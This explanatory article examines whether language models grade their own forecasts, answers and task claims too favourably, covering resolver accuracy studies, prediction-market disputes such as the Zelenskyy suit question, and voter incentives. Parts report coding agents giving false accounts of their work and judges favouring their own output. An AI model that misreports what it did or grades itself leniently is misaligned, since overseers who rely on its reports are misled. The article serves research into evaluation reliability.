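# When AI systems resolve their own forecasts and claims: how biased is the grading?

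## Who makes the claim, who grades it, and what bias means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and put probabilities on future events. Someone then has to decide whether the answer was right, the software works or the event happened. People used to do this grading, but increasingly a language model does it, often the same one that produced the work. A model grading its own work may be more generous than an independent judge would be. Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens and by how much.

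For example, a model might read the news in October 2025 and give an 80% chance that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) will report at least 2,000 measles cases for the year. Three months later, the same model searches the web and judges from the results that the count reached 2,000. The forecast then goes into the model's track record as a good one.

The 80% is invented, but the question and the arrangement are real. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write 1,499 such questions, forecast the outcomes and, in mid January 2026, resolve them. The best of the five forecasting set-ups they ran on the full set used Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three copies of an agent (a model that can search the web and take other actions by itself), also running on Gemini 3 Pro, resolved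 the questions. They used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 only where the three copies disagreed. Models are attractive for this job because resolving questions by hand is slow. An expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions by hand for comparison, and careful checking took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance. At that pace the full set would take about 325 hours.

### The parts of a resolution

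In the measles case, the predictor is the model that gave the 80%. The resolution criteria are the written rule for what counts as the event happening. The instructions for forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and test environment, list what such a rule contains: the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date. In the measles case, these are 2,000 or more cases, the CDC's own count and 31 December. The evidence is whatever someone can find in January that bears on the rule, perhaps the CDC's page or only a news story about it. The resolver reads the evidence against the criteria and decides yes or no. If nobody can judge the question under its criteria, the resolver voids it, which removes it from scoring. An independent reference is a verdict from a source with no tie to the predictor, such as the expert who checked the 100 questions.

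*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), writes a forecast as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | Iₜ). Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and Iₜ is the information available at time t, before the resolution date. In this notation, Z is known once that date has passed. In practice, a resolver gives a verdict, R, and people treat it as equal to Z. The resolver's mistakes don't necessarily favour anyone, but they bias the grading if their direction depends on who made the forecast.

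Forecasting and resolving are also different skills. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, points out that a forecaster needs calibration, meaning that events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, whereas resolving is closer to checking a fact. A model could forecast well and still resolve questions carelessly. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, have had to take resolution seriously because money depends on it. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, has an internal team resolve its markets using sources named in advance. UMA, the system Polymarket uses for resolution, accepts an outcome that someone has backed with a deposit unless another party challenges it within a set period.

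### What one verdict is worth

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. The 80% measles forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. A forecaster who gives 50% on every question scores 0.25.

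Forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a forecaster who states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so a forecaster can look skilled because the questions were easy.

In practice, the y in the formula is the resolver's verdict. If the resolver wrongly turns a no into a yes, the 80% forecast's score improves by 0.60. A rival's 60% forecast on the same question improves by only 0.20, so the gap between the two scores shifts by 0.40. In general, the gap shifts by twice the difference between the two probabilities, or 2(p₁ − p₂).

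This makes rankings fairly sensitive to biased grading. Bosse and colleagues report an average score of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5. If two forecasters differ by twenty percentage points on each question, about four wrong verdicts per hundred, all favoring the same forecaster, would create a gap of that size. Wrong verdicts that sometimes favored one and sometimes the other would mostly cancel. Nothing suggests that biased grading explains Gemini's lead.

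### Three things a model may grade

For a forecast, the check is the world, and the check arrives late. No grader, however honest, can settle the measles question in October.

A task claim is a statement by an agent that it has done something, such as fixing a bug. It can usually be checked straight away against a test or a record of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept giving missing-table errors. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, which showed that the claim was false. The agent's routine had been discarding every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment.

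Answers vary more in how easily they can be checked. A school mathematics problem has an answer key, but a legal essay has none that a simple program can apply, and the closest substitute is expert opinion, which is expensive. The German public law benchmark *GPBam* (2026) therefore relies on LLM judges, which are large language models that score or compare pieces of work, typically against written criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with a systematic study of the method in 2023, which already found that capable models could grade at scale but had systematic biases. *GPBam* uses three judges, each from a different developer, partly to limit the influence of any judge's preference for related models.

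### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a model gives its own essay 81 points out of 100 and a panel of experts gives it 70. The model might be favouring itself, but there are two more ordinary explanations.

Some grading errors are random: the grader misread something, and on another day it might have erred the other way. Paleka and colleagues treat wrong or ambiguous resolutions of forecasts as label noise in this sense. Random error can look like favouritism. If researchers look only at comparisons in which a model's own answer was the worse one, every mistaken vote by that model is a vote for itself, even if it was close to guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answers with another model's and found that this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier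 methods had measured.

Another is general leniency, a tendency to mark everyone generously. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. The harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although all 12 agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better. Repeated scoring reduces random error but not leniency. When a model scored the same essay several times, its average became steadier but did not reach human accuracy.

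Self-leniency is how much more favourably a grader scores its own work than equally good work by others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) defines self-bias in much the same way, with a reliable independent judge deciding what counts as equally good. A small grid of invented numbers shows why the definition needs all its parts. Each number is an average over many pieces of work, so random error mostly cancels out.

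| Grader | Work by model A | Work by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 62 |
| Human experts | 70 | 60 |

Reading along the top row, model A puts its own work 16 points ahead of B's. Much of that is deserved, since the experts also put A ahead, by 10. Reading down the first column, A gives its own work 11 points more than the experts do. But A also gives B's work 5 points more than they do, so 5 of the 11 are general leniency. Either route, once corrected, leaves 6 points, and those 6 are A's self-leniency:

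(81 − 65) − (70 − 60) = 6

The same sum for model B gives (62 − 70) − (60 − 70) = 2, so B is slightly self-lenient even though it grades its own work below A's. Without the experts' row, the two models' grades would give only their total self-leniency, (81 − 65) − (70 − 62) = 8, with no way to divide it between them. The sums also assume that a grader is equally lenient toward good and bad work, which real graders may not be. Estimating self-leniency from messier data takes regression models or matched comparisons, which follow the same logic as the grid.

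Both traps occur with real judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose sets of story ingredients from a shared pool, then grade all ten models' choices without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own choices an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the other models' choices 3.79. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's choices among the best, so that gap alone doesn't establish bias. The average gap across judges nearly disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the choices.

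*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, describes a model in Model B's position. Qwen's answers ranked first in fewer than one percent of judgments, but as a judge, Qwen still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Counting only how often Qwen picked itself as the winner would not have revealed this difference.

The faults differ slightly for forecasts, because all forecasters on a question share one verdict. Resolving questions yes too readily helps every forecaster that gave a high probability, whether or not the resolver was one of them. Self-leniency would appear only if the verdict depended on which forecast was the resolver's own. One could test for it by having models A and B resolve, from the same evidence, questions on which A gave 80% and B gave 20%, and checking whether A resolves them yes more often than B does. But A might also do so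 because it resolves questions yes more readily in general, so the test also needs questions on which the two forecasts are reversed.

### Why the question matters now

Developers and researchers increasingly rank models on benchmarks that other models write and grade, as the forecasting and law examples show. A judge that favours its own work could raise its own rank. Scoring every model too generously by the same amount would not change the order, but the scores would overstate absolute quality.

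Grading errors matter more when the grades are used for training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and then train on those verdicts. The set-up deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that the model passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed at about 0.20. Self-grading failed here, but this is weak evidence that the model was especially lenient towards its own answers, because judges from two unrelated model families also accepted most of its wrong answers after training. The main problem seems to be that the judges accept plausible answers too readily, whoever wrote them.

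The problem arises in ordinary use when agents report on their own work. A developer who gives an agent a long programming job often reads little beyond the agent's summary. Yang and colleagues checked 435 such reports against the record of what the agents had done, and 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported. This figure measures how reliable the reports are, but we can't infer from it whether the same agents would have been stricter about another agent's work.

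### Strong evidence for answers and task claims, thin for forecasts

Researchers can generate thousands of answers and compare many judges on each one, and the better studies now separate self-leniency from effects that resemble it. Self-leniency remains in several settings after this separation, though not in the story experiment. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers judges that work through a list of specific criteria, which should leave less room for taste. Among the texts most predictable to each judge, judges still clearly preferred their own output on programming problems and very slightly preferred it on health questions. Claims about completed tasks can be checked reliably against tests and records, so there is little doubt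 that agents often claim more than they have done.

Direct evidence on forecasts is scarce. The expert who checked 100 of the resolutions in Bosse and colleagues' study found four errors, far too few to show whether the grading favoured Gemini's own predictions. Kota tested three models as resolvers on 1,189 Kalshi questions, but the models had not forecast those questions, so the test could not show whether they favour their own forecasts. Figures from essays or medical answers are a poor substitute, because a grader has much more freedom in judging how well an essay argues its case than in reading a number from a CDC table named in the criteria. If resolvers do favour their own forecasts, the bias is most likely to appear on questions where the criteria are loose or the evidence is missing.

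## How accurately models resolve forecasting questions

The error rate of automated resolvers limits how far self-leniency could distort forecast scores, because a resolver can only favour someone by getting a question wrong. Several groups have measured this error rate. The most detailed measurement comes from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI tools for web research and forecasting.

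### The FutureSearch study

The study used an automated pipeline to produce its questions. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, agents turned 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents then rated the drafts. One judged whether an agent would later be able to resolve the question automatically, and only drafts rated "very certainly yes" went through. After all the filters, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine. The study's accuracy figures therefore describe questions that a model had already judged easy to resolve. That selection makes sense for a benchmark, but the same resolver would probably do worse on the questions people happen to ask.

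All the questions had deadlines on or before 31 December, and the resolvers worked between 15 and 22 January 2026. Each of the three Gemini 3 Pro agents searched the web and returned a verdict with an argument for it. The published prompt instructs the agent to read the criteria extremely literally, to search hard for the source named in them, and not to stop at a search snippet that suggests an answer. It also instructs the agent to point out the weak spots in its argument so that a person could find a mistake quickly.

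The three agents agreed on 1,368 questions, and no other model checked those verdicts. They disagreed on the remaining 131 (8.7%), where an agent running on Opus 4.5 made the final decision. Opus agreed with the Gemini majority 74% of the time, so it overturned at most about 34 verdicts. Some of the disagreement was chance, since the two agents with identical prompts differed on 70 questions. Each of them differed from the third agent, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. Overall, 436 questions resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no and 5 were void.

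The expert found four errors among 100 randomly chosen questions, and they did not favor either yes or no. The system resolved one question yes that should have been no, and one no that should have been yes. The other two should have been void because the data their criteria relied on was unavailable.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they initially treated every possible error rate as equally likely, so four errors in 100 give an estimate of 5/102. Across the full set, this implies about 73 wrong verdicts, with an interval from 24 to 147. The expert used AI assistance, so even the expert's reference verdicts are not wholly independent of language models.

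### Snippets and things that did not happen

Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets without checking whether they came from a source that the criteria allowed. It did this despite the prompt, and Bosse and colleagues describe the model as generally poor at following instructions. They also connect this habit to its tendency not to void questions. The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions, and all five voids came from Opus. The prompt may have contributed to the low number of voids, since it lists only yes and no as possible verdicts and mentions voiding in passing.

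A question about road safety grants shows how much the choice of model can matter. The question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a particular programme on its website between 15 October and 31 December. By January, the live page could no longer settle this, because it showed only its current contents. Gemini resolved the question anyway, based on a "last updated" date on the page that fell inside the window. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognised that the page could not settle the question or looked up copies from the right weeks in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

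Proving that something did not happen is even harder. If an event is big enough, finding no news reports of it is good evidence that it didn't happen. An agent searching the news would find out if the United States had attacked Greenland, for example. But one of the study's questions asked whether the US sanctions office, OFAC, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain executive orders. Such additions may get no press coverage at all, so a lack of reports tells an agent very little. The Gemini agents resolved this question incorrectly. To resolve it correctly, an agent would have to search OFAC's own database, and most current agents struggle with pages that require filling in a form or clicking to load more data. They also have trouble extracting particular figures from long PDF documents. They can usually find the same information repeated on an ordinary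 web page, but they sometimes misread these second-hand accounts.

Using three agents does not help much with errors of this kind, because voting catches only the mistakes that one copy makes and another doesn't. If all three copies of Gemini search the news, find nothing and resolve the question as no, they agree, and the question never goes to the tiebreaker.

### Gemini as both forecaster and resolver

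Gemini 3 Pro was the main resolver and also produced the best-scoring forecasts. The published results include no scores under a different resolver, so they can't show whether Gemini's role as resolver raised its score. Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the questions to check how stable the ranking was, and Gemini came first in every one. This shows that its lead does not depend on a lucky selection of questions. But the resampling left each question's verdict unchanged, so it could not detect whether the verdicts favoured Gemini throughout.

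The set-up seems to rule out the crudest kind of favouritism. The resolver's prompt contained the question, some background and the criteria, but no forecasts, so Gemini could not know it was grading its own forecast. Gemini also had not done the research behind its forecasts. Because it came out too late in 2025 to do so, Bosse and colleagues had it produce probabilities from notes that GPT-5 had gathered from the web in October. GPT-5 made its own forecasts from the same notes.

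A model could still bias the grading in its own favor without seeing its forecast, if it makes the same assumptions when it forecasts and when it resolves. Suppose Gemini gives a set of obscure sanctions a 10% chance and GPT-5 gives them 30%. In January, Gemini finds no reports of the sanctions and resolves the question no. If the sanctions did go through, the mistake improves both models' scores, but Gemini's improves more. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this happened. A simple test would be to have GPT-5 or Opus resolve all 1,499 questions and see whether Gemini's lead over GPT-5 shrinks.

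### What a flipped verdict does to the score

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the event doesn't happen, and the resolver wrongly decides that it did. The question's Brier score should have been p² and is instead (1 − p)². The score improves by

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

Wrongly resolving a no as a yes improves the score of an 80% forecast by 0.60, as in the measles example, a 95% forecast by 0.90, and a 55% forecast by only 0.10. When the forecast probability p is below 50%, that mistake worsens the score, and the opposite mistake, resolving a yes as a no, improves it by 1 − 2p. A favourable error therefore helps most when the forecaster was confident and wrong.

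Now take 100 forecasts at 80%, of which 70 come true. The 70 hits score 0.04 each and the 30 misses score 0.64 each:

(70 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.220

If the resolver turns three of the misses into hits, the score becomes

(73 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.202

Three wrong verdicts in a hundred have improved the score by 0.018, which is more than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the FutureSearch study.

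This comparison slightly overstates the risk to a ranking, because the same three verdicts also apply to a rival's forecasts. If the rival gave 60% every time, the gap between their scores would move by only 0.012. The full 0.018 counts only against a rival who gave 50% or lower.

As calculated earlier, if the two models' forecasts were 20 percentage points apart, about four wrong verdicts per hundred, all in Gemini's favour, would produce its lead. The expert found two wrong yes-or-no verdicts in 100. Even if every error at that rate had favoured Gemini, they would explain only about half of its lead, so biased grading is unlikely to account for all of it. It still might, because the true error rate could be well above 2%, and fewer errors would be enough on questions where the two models disagreed more sharply.

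Random errors also change the scores, and they hurt good forecasters most. Someone who gives 80% to 100 events, 80 of which happen, should score 0.160. If the resolver gets a random 5% of the verdicts wrong, the expected score is 0.178. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.250 with or without the errors. Random errors at a rate like the one in the FutureSearch study would therefore make the best forecasters look somewhat closer to the rest than they are.

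### Other resolvers, on other questions

The remaining accuracy figures come from different questions and different answer keys, so they are hard to compare with one another.

The oldest result comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a language model write questions with known answers from news articles, then checked the answers with Perplexity, an AI search service. They report an error rate below 5% in their own testing. This is similar to the FutureSearch result from more than a year later, but on easier questions, many of which came straight from a news story that reported the outcome. The pipeline also discarded 2,095 of 4,762 questions at the Perplexity stage, so the error rate describes only the remaining 56%.

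Prediction markets offer a harder test, because people wrote the questions without a model resolver in mind. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket questions, each with more than $100,000 of trading. Their system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected the full text of relevant web pages, and then had the model reason from those pages to an answer. Its answers matched the market's official outcome 89.3% of the time. They published the test through Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, so they had some interest in a good result.

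Accuracy varied widely by subject. GPT-4o was right on 99.7% of sports questions, but only 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of politics questions. Many sites report the final score of a football match. The model had much more trouble with questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Journalists rarely count such things, so there may be no page with the answer, and the model has to count from posts and articles with muddled dates. Vass and colleagues found that putting explicit dates in the question helped, though they don't say by how much.

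UMA, which resolves questions for Polymarket, has built its own AI resolver, described in UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth* (2025). A first attempt in about mid-2024 reached only 60% accuracy, mainly because the agent could not reliably retrieve up-to-date information. Its successor, the Optimistic Truth Bot, uses Perplexity for factual questions and can write and run code for numerical ones. Another part of the system reviews each answer and can make the bot wait and try again later. In June 2025 the bot was running alongside UMA's real process without submitting answers to it. It was right about 78% of the time across all markets, and about 95% of the time when early and ambiguous cases were excluded.

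The gap between those two numbers comes partly from timing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, cites another UMA report that puts the bot's accuracy at 75%. A good part of the shortfall came from answers submitted too early. That is a different fault from misreading the evidence, and waiting would remove much of it. The FutureSearch agents did not face this problem because they started two weeks after the last deadline. On sports and asset prices, where the bot could often take the answer from a data feed, it was right 99.3% of the time.

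Allen and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy for the answers that people submit to UMA, well above both GPT-4o and the Truth Bot on market questions. But the comparison probably favors people. UMA's *Managed Proposers* explains that a proposed answer becomes the official outcome if nobody disputes it in time, and UMA reports in a separate post that 98% of answers are undisputed. If the 98.2% measures agreement with official outcomes, most of the human answers count as correct because nobody challenged them. A bot whose answers aren't submitted to UMA doesn't get this benefit, and its correct answer would be marked wrong if a person had submitted a wrong one that nobody disputed.

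| Resolver | Date of report | Questions | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | December 2024 | Written by a model from news articles, then filtered | Above 95% | Paleka and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket questions | 89.3% | Vass and colleagues |
| Truth Bot | June 2025 | Polymarket questions of all types | About 78% | UMA |
| Truth Bot | June 2025 | The same, without early or ambiguous cases | About 95% | UMA |
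| Gemini 3 Pro, with Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker | January 2026 | Written and filtered by models; 100 checked by an expert | About 95% | Bosse and colleagues |
| Human proposers | Cited in August 2026 | Questions submitted to UMA | 98.2% | Allen and colleagues |

Accuracy seems to depend at least as much on the questions as on the model. The same bot's accuracy rises from 78% to 95% when the awkward cases are excluded, and GPT-4o, an older model than Gemini 3 Pro, was almost perfect on sports. Newer models probably resolve questions better than any in the table, but an accuracy figure for "AI resolvers" would mean little without a description of the questions. Bias could affect very few sports resolutions but considerably more political ones.

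### GPT and Qwen forecasts under GPT and Qwen judges

These figures don't show whether a model's errors favour its own forecasts. That could be tested by having two models each resolve questions that both have forecast, but a limited search found no study that does this for ordinary yes-or-no questions. One reason may be that many forecasting benchmarks don't need a model to resolve questions. For example, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored forecasts on 1,367 events against outcomes from prediction markets, and used an LLM judge only to rate the reasoning behind the forecasts.

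The closest substitute is a September 2026 study of forecasts about research, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier machine-learning papers on a topic and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue in the following months. They did this for 52 topics at 12 monthly cut-off dates, for a total of 624 rounds. For each idea, a text-similarity search then found the ten closest papers from the months after the cut-off.

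An LLM judge compared the idea with each of these papers and rated the match from 0 to 3 on each of problem, method and the idea's specific novelty. A paper fulfilled the forecast if its problem and method ratings added up to at least 5 and its novelty rating was at least 2. The main score is the share of rounds in which at least one of the five ideas was fulfilled.

GPT-4.1 and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family made the forecasts, each using five methods of condensing the earlier papers. Two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, separately graded the same forecasts. Qwen3.5-9B was also a forecaster, so it graded its own forecasts, while GPT-4.1-mini graded those of the larger model GPT-4.1, from the same family. The table averages the scores over the five methods.

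| Forecaster | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

If each judge favoured its own family, the Qwen judge would raise the three Qwen forecasters by more than it raised GPT-4.1. For the two older Qwen models it did, but only by one or two hundredths. With its own forecasts it did the opposite, and scored them 0.10 lower than the GPT judge had. The sum used earlier for models A and B, applied to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, gives

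(0.66 − 0.40) − (0.69 − 0.30) = −0.13

The two judges' combined self-leniency is negative here. Li and colleagues conclude that their results give no reason to assume a uniform advantage for forecasts from the judge's own model family.

One of the result's several weaknesses is that some judgments failed. The GPT judge had no recorded failures, but the Qwen judge sometimes returned output that the scoring program could not read, and a forecast got no credit for those comparisons. The most affected forecaster was an additional one that Li and colleagues had trained, for which every judgment failed in 72 of the 624 rounds. They therefore treat all of the Qwen judge's scores as provisional. But failures cannot explain why Qwen3.5-9B marked itself down, because only 20 of its 141,850 judgments on its own forecasts failed, affecting 18 of 3,120 rounds across the five methods.

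A bigger problem is that the sign of the difference depends on the pass mark. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required full marks for specificity. With the best of the five methods, this rule lowered the score of Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts from 0.53 to 0.05 under the GPT judge, but only from 0.50 to 0.19 when Qwen3.5-9B judged them itself. Qwen3.5-9B was therefore the more generous judge of its own work under the stricter rule, though it may give full marks more readily to any model's forecasts. Either way, it is risky to read the −0.13 as evidence that models grade themselves harshly.

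Research ideas also differ from ordinary forecasting questions because the forecaster writes the prediction, whereas the criteria for the measles question were fixed before anyone made a forecast. A vague prediction is easier to fulfil, whichever judge grades it. GPT-4.1-mini rated a sample of 832 ideas for breadth without seeing any later papers. Of the narrowest ideas, 21% turned out to have a match, compared with 41% of the broadest. The Qwen2.5 models wrote broader ideas than GPT-4.1, which may partly explain why they scored higher under both judges.

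The most important limitation is that the study has no reliable human verdicts to compare the judges against. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight members of the research group labelled 340 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the judge's marks. They agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the Qwen judge had declared a match, the human labels supported it 46% of the time. In a previous attempt, a single expert had supported 90% of the judge's matches, but that expert had reconsidered disagreements after reading the judge's reasons. Without a more reliable reference, there is no way to tell whether Qwen3.5-9B was too harsh on its own forecasts or the GPT judge was too lenient.

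## Ambiguous resolution criteria, disputes and voided forecasts

Even resolution criteria written before any forecast can fit more than one answer. The resolver then has to choose, and one that would benefit from a particular answer can pick it without making an obvious mistake. The best records of such cases come from prediction markets, where traders who lose money tend to object in public.

### Where the wording leaves a choice

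A question can be hard to resolve because it depends on a word that nobody defined, such as "suit" or "agreement", or because its author didn't foresee the outcome. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, mention a Polymarket question on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship that allowed exactly one winner. The organisers declared two, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, so no available answer matched the result.

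Criteria that rely on "credible reporting" raise a different problem, because they rarely specify what to do when reports disagree. Deadlines can also be ambiguous, since a rule may set when the event must happen but not when the resolver must check. WorldMonitor, a website that tracks world events and publishes forecasts, once had questions that depended on a count of cyber threats in a data feed that listed each record for less than a day. For one forecast, the count was 112 an hour after the deadline and 0 by the eighteenth hour, so the verdict depended on when the program checked the feed.

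When the data are missing altogether, as with the road safety grants page, a resolver can void the question or treat their absence as a no. Either choice is defensible, but they affect the forecaster's score differently.

The rules may also change after a question opens. Polymarket can post clarifications, which according to its documentation should not change the question's basic meaning. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions up to the end of November 2025 and found 1,549 clarifications from the questions' creators. Creators posted most of them after the question had gone live but before anyone had proposed an answer. That is a reasonable time to clear up a doubt, but anyone who traded earlier did so under the looser wording.

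### From a proposal to a vote

Under UMA's procedure, a proposed answer backed by a deposit becomes final unless someone challenges it in time. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the principle as assuming honesty first.

On Polymarket's newer contracts, a first challenge usually cancels the proposal and starts another round. A second challenge can send the question to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, or locked into the system. Voters can answer yes, no, an even split or "too early". A "too early" ruling pays nobody and sends the question back for a new proposal.

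According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, voters vote in secret and those in the minority pay a penalty. The penalty is meant to discourage people from voting for obvious untruths. But because it depends on how others vote, someone who expects the majority to be wrong still does better by voting with them.

Few questions get this far. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Of these, 1,403 led to a new round. Another 176, on the newer contracts, were settled without a further round, which is the path that can include a vote. Settlement typically came three to four days after the second dispute.

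People disputed about 2.6% of first proposals on one older version of the contract and 0.3% on the newest version in the data. The newest version can limit proposals to an approved list of people, which might explain the difference. But Nechepurenko couldn't establish which questions had that limit, and the questions may also have differed between versions.

A dispute doesn't necessarily mean the criteria were vague. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the challenges in its Polymarket data arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified resolution time. Disputes have become more common since Nechepurenko's data ended. Market Briefs, a financial newsletter, reports that 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

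### The Zelenskyy suit question

The most famous dispute is over a Polymarket question from spring 2025, which asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothing since the Russian invasion, even on formal occasions. The rules, reproduced on Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, required a genuine photograph or video of Zelenskyy "wearing a suit", taken and released between 22 May and 30 June. The resolution source was to be "a consensus of credible reporting".

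The rules excluded AI-generated images but did not define "suit". They also didn't specify how many outlets make a consensus or whether a photo caption counts.

On 24 June Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and dark trousers, without a tie. Traders who had bet on yes argued that the outfit met most definitions of a suit. One of them added that, under the rules, the outcome depended on what the media reported, not on the resolver's opinion of the clothes. Traders on the other side replied that the jacket was too stylised for a suit. They also had a precedent, because UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

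People also disagreed about the count of press reports, which should have been an easier way to settle the matter. According to DL News, most outlets that covered the event wrote that Zelenskyy wore a suit. Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute* found only two credible outlets that did, Politico and PBS. The difference seems to come from borderline descriptions, such as "black suit jacket" in one report and "suit-style jackets" in another. A resolver that accepted these would count many more reports of a suit than one that required the word "suit" on its own.

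The question went through three disputes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share of voting power behind each answer:

| Date of dispute | Winning answer | Share for the winner | Share for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Too early | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | Too early | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No | 93.25% | 5.44% |

On 1 July, just before the second voting period, Polymarket posted a clarification that credible reporting had not reached a consensus that Zelenskyy had worn a suit, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Narrative Escalates*. By applying the rule to the evidence rather than only explaining it, Polymarket came close to announcing the answer. It also gave each voter a strong hint about how the others would vote.

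The market resolved to "no" on 8 July, after people had traded $242 million on it, according to Polymarket Guide. The ruling is hard to call simply wrong, because more facts about the jacket would not have settled the argument. The scores of two forecasters who disagreed on this question would have depended on how the resolver read two undefined phrases.

### Voters with money on the answer

UMA token holders who vote on a disputed market may also hold shares in it. These voters help resolve their own predictions, much like a model that grades its own forecast, but they also have a cash incentive.

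Liu and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. Once the true answer looks clear, shares in the losing answer become very cheap. Someone who buys 100,000 of them at 10 cents each and then swings the vote to that answer would turn $10,000 into $100,000. UMA's main defence is that a corrupt ruling should lower the value of its token, which would hurt the voters who hold it. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss has no fixed relation to the profit from any one market. The vote is also final, so traders who lose to a bad ruling can't appeal to an independent body.

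The Wall Street Journal analysed blockchain records in May 2026 and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket trading accounts, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets supplied more than half of the votes. Market Briefs reports that the same analysis found more than 300 disputes over the past year in which some voters held open positions in the market they were ruling on.

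These figures count voters who had a stake, but they don't measure whether the stake changed their votes. Some of those voters may have bet on the answer they thought was right. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and argued that voters lose money if people stop trusting the system. One could measure bias by comparing how voters with and without positions voted in the same dispute, and checking whether those with positions favoured the side they had bet on.

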